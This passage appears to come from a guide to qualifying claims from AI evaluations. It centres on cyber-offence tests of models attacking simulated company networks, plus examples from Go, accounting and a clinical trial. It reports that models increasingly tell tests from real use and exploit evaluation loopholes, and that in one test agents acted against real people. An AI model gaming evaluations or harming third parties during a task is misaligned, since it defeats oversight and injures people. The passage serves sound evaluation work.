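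The shared name caused a misunderstanding. Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many security tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found that some of those tests had used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that even a large difference in ability would barely show.

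Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI considered the two separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The size of the lead is therefore quite uncertain, though the improvement is well supported.

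The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for such searches, so people may have found more flaws mainly because they were looking harder. The maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview on their software, which had been heavily checked and already searched by other AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. A single sentence about "cyber skills" can't express both findings.

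### The parts of a qualified claim

A qualified claim contains the information a reader needs to work out where the result applies. The table lists eight parts of such a claim and fills them in for the April test.

| Part | Claude Mythos Preview, 32-step attack |
|---|---|
| System version and harness | The first checkpoint the institute tested, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Task and conditions | Taking over a small simulated company network |
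| Number of attempts | 10, of which 3 succeeded |
| Help given | Access to the network and an order to attack it |
| Known differences from the setting of use | No defenders, few security tools, no penalty for alerts |
| Likely direction of error | Too high for well-defended networks, too low for attackers with larger budgets |
| Evidence that would change the claim | Attempts on a network with active defenders |
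| Date | April 2026 |

Written out, the claim might be:

In April 2026 a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview took over a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It started with access to the network and could use 100 million tokens per attempt. A larger budget would probably improve its results. Nobody was defending the network, so the model would probably do worse against a well-defended company. Attempts against active defenders would show how far the result extends.

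Evaluators most often leave out the direction of error. A reader told only that "the simulation differs from real networks" cannot tell whether the result is too high or too low. The institute did give a direction, writing that the missing defences made its simulations easier targets and that it expected performance to keep rising with more computation.

The institute's May report also contains a good short example. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, provided the tasks resemble those in the institute's own collection. The institute says this low limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because without it recent models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon.

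A headline is too short for all eight parts, but it can include the system, the task, and the condition that would most change a reader's decision. For the April test, that condition is "weakly defended".

### Three claims rewritten

Overstated claims about understanding, general ability and operational value tend to leave out different parts. The Go program KataGo provides an example of the first. Someone impressed by its record might write, "KataGo understands Go." A claim that fits the evidence would be longer:

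KataGo beats any human in ordinary play. In 2023 it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur who played without a computer's help, using a strategy that a program had discovered. Its developers then trained it on positions from that strategy, but in 2024 newly trained attackers could still beat it. Few opponents search for weaknesses this way, so these losses understate how well it plays against most people. A later version that held out against new attackers would give good evidence that it recognises the danger in general.

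The rewritten claim omits the word "understands", and a reader learns more from it. Anyone who wants to keep the word can say which kind of understanding they mean.

For general ability, take the sentence "Claude Opus 5 is better at accounting than junior accountants." The evidence came from Mercor's small comparison:

In 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed four simplified accounting tasks in all 20 attempts, while 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on the same tasks. Because the test had only four tasks, the model's success rate on others of the same kind could be as low as about 47%. Real accounts are messier, so it would probably succeed less often at work. If it passed 60 different tasks drawn at random from accountants' work, we could be 95% confident that it would succeed on more than 95% of such tasks.

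This version still leaves out the harness and the help given, which readers need to compare the result with another model's. The narrow wording matters because a model's abilities can be very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls performance "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that seem simpler. So success on a hard accounting task is a poor reason to assume success on an easy one.

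"AI Consult makes patients healthier" is a claim about operational value. The trial in Kenya supports something weaker:

> A trial of AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o, stopped enrolling patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians could use the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the true effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer to one more. Clinicians ignored much of the tool's good advice, so it might help more if they followed it. A larger trial with a current model could change this conclusion.

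The failure rate was 2.2% for patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% for patients whose clinicians didn't. Including both rates is essential here because 2.2% sounds excellent on its own.

### Claims of danger and claims of usefulness

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what people will do if they accept the claim. If acting on a claim costs C and brings a benefit B only if the claim is true, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true exceeds C/B. Suppose a company can spend £20,000 on better security, which it expects to save £1 million if a model can break into networks like its own. It should spend the money if the probability that the model can do this is above 2%. If the same amount would buy an AI system that saves £25,000 if it works reliably, the probability that it does must be above 80%. Evidence that makes each claim 50% likely therefore justifies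 paying for the security but not for the AI system.

One success is enough to show that something dangerous is possible. An attacker can also try again, on the same company or on others. At a success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 97% of the time, and at 7% they do so about half the time. Real attempts on one company aren't independent, since a failed one may alert its staff, but an attacker with a thousand targets doesn't need to succeed at any particular one. Harm can also happen without anyone intending it. In 10 of 122 runs of a test the AI Security Institute ran in the summer, agents acted against real people and organisations.

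A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. Even after ten failures in a row, we could be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 26%. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's second network, which imitates a site with industrial machinery. The institute warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such machinery, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, the newer checkpoint had solved the network.

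Evaluators have further reasons to distrust a reassuring result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial with novices later found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a real one, so adding the safeguards still looks reasonable.

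Many useful tools could do harm in some circumstances, so a government deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know more than whether an attack is possible. It also needs to know how often the attack would work, what it would cost, and how much the new model adds to what attackers already had. Epoch AI's doubts about flaw-finding concern that last question. If older models could already find most of the same flaws, restricting the new one would give less protection than its results alone suggest.

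A company might want to use Mythos Preview to check its own network for weaknesses. A completed attack would be useful even if the success rate were low, because it would reveal a way in. A run that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If the model's success rate on vulnerable networks is 30%, it would fail ten times in a row only 3% of the time. If the rate is 7%, it would do so 48% of the time. Both rates are compatible with 3 successes in 10, so the company can't treat ten failed attacks as a sign that its network is safe.

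Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. Anyone who claims that a system is useful should therefore state how often it succeeds, on how many different tasks, and what happens when it fails.

### New evidence in December

Some of the evidence listed in the April conclusion as grounds for extending it was published on 1 December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no route deliberately left open by the designers. The two OpenAI models in the title solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

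EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the exact counts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, for which the exact interval is 74% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. "All 11 completed runs" is the correct wording for GPT-6 Astra, because "11 of 12" would wrongly count the fault as a failure of the model and "every run" would leave it out.

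These results add no evidence about Mythos Preview, because the institute has not yet tested it or any other company's model on this network. They do make it much harder to argue that AI can attack only weakly defended systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the remaining limits: OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All three probably made success more likely than it would be for someone using the public model against a real company. Even so, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. If other runs cost about the same, an attacker could pay for a hundred attempts with $5,000.

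Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) with the results, without waiting for a test with active defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's advice that organisations reassess their resilience now. That advice is consistent with the C/B rule, because checking defences costs far less than a successful attack.

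### When caution does harm

Evaluators who have seen many overstated claims may hedge everything, which also does harm. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A manager who read this might have put off installing the fixes. Two months later the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

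The rise doesn't fully vindicate the June warning. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and many used cheap models that anyone can download, so the attacks are poor evidence of what the most advanced models can do. But in April the AI Security Institute had advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs, basic measures that make familiar weaknesses harder to exploit. The Institute's uncertainty about well-defended systems was no reason to delay those measures.

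Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Evaluators can't remove the dilemma by choosing softer words, and if "may" appears in every sentence, readers can't tell a minor doubt from a serious one. Evaluators help more by stating what the test showed without hedging, attaching each doubt to the part of the claim it affects, and keeping their advice separate.

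Exaggerated warnings make the next warning easier to ignore. The institute's claim in April was narrow enough to still be true in September. If it had instead predicted a wave of break-ins at well-defended companies, a quiet summer would have damaged its credibility.

Statistical caution can also conceal a real difference. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says that a model with 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, and that a model with 87 may be no better because the two intervals overlap. This is sound advice for 83 and 87, but treating every overlap as inconclusive is too strict. A model with 92 correct has an interval of 85% to 96%, which also overlaps with the first. Suppose both models answered the same questions, and the second got everything right that the first did, plus nine more. If they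 were equally good, all nine differences would favor the same model only once in 256 times (2 × 0.5⁹), so the evaluator should report that the second model did better.

### Official guidance and the audit trail

Official guidance on reporting evaluations is new and mostly voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for automated benchmarks and asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the draft's advice on reporting, which is to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify claims, and avoid generalising beyond what the benchmark covers. A companion publication, announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of reporting results may confuse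 different notions of performance. For example, presenting the success rate on a benchmark's own items as the rate on similar items would merge the first two of the five claims people base on a score.

Nine countries and the European Union work together on such guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. It warns that evaluators who automate their grading may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity. The network's document leaves the interpretation of results to others. NIST's draft on measuring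 real-world impact, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until October.

ISED gives the fullest advice on what to publish. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test and the use it is meant to inform, the method, the system's version and settings, and the result's uncertainty and limits. It also recommends disclosing any relationship with the developer, a useful addition to the eight parts above because a company testing its own product has an interest in the result. ISED's advice leaves out the evidence that would change the claim, an important omission because a conclusion reached in April can need revising by December.

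Buyers mostly see scores on leaderboards and in sales material, not in the evaluator's own report. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model, without learning that some of the tasks were faulty or that models may have seen the answers. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and include how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did to keep answers from leaking, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

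Companies already disclose a little of this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it added an asterisk to one coding score, noting that laboratories had found evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar footnote when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can't tell from either note how much of the score to discount. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark, but disclosed nothing about its contents, so nobody outside the company can check the score. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to internal benchmarks.

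The main objection is that some details should stay secret. If an evaluator publishes the test items, developers may train on them, and a full account of a hacking test could help attackers. ISED therefore recommends that evaluators withhold such material from the public, describe how they built and checked the test, and share more with trusted bodies. An audit trail can work the same way. An outside reviewer could examine Expert-SWE and publish the number of faulty tasks and the score on the sound ones without revealing the tasks.
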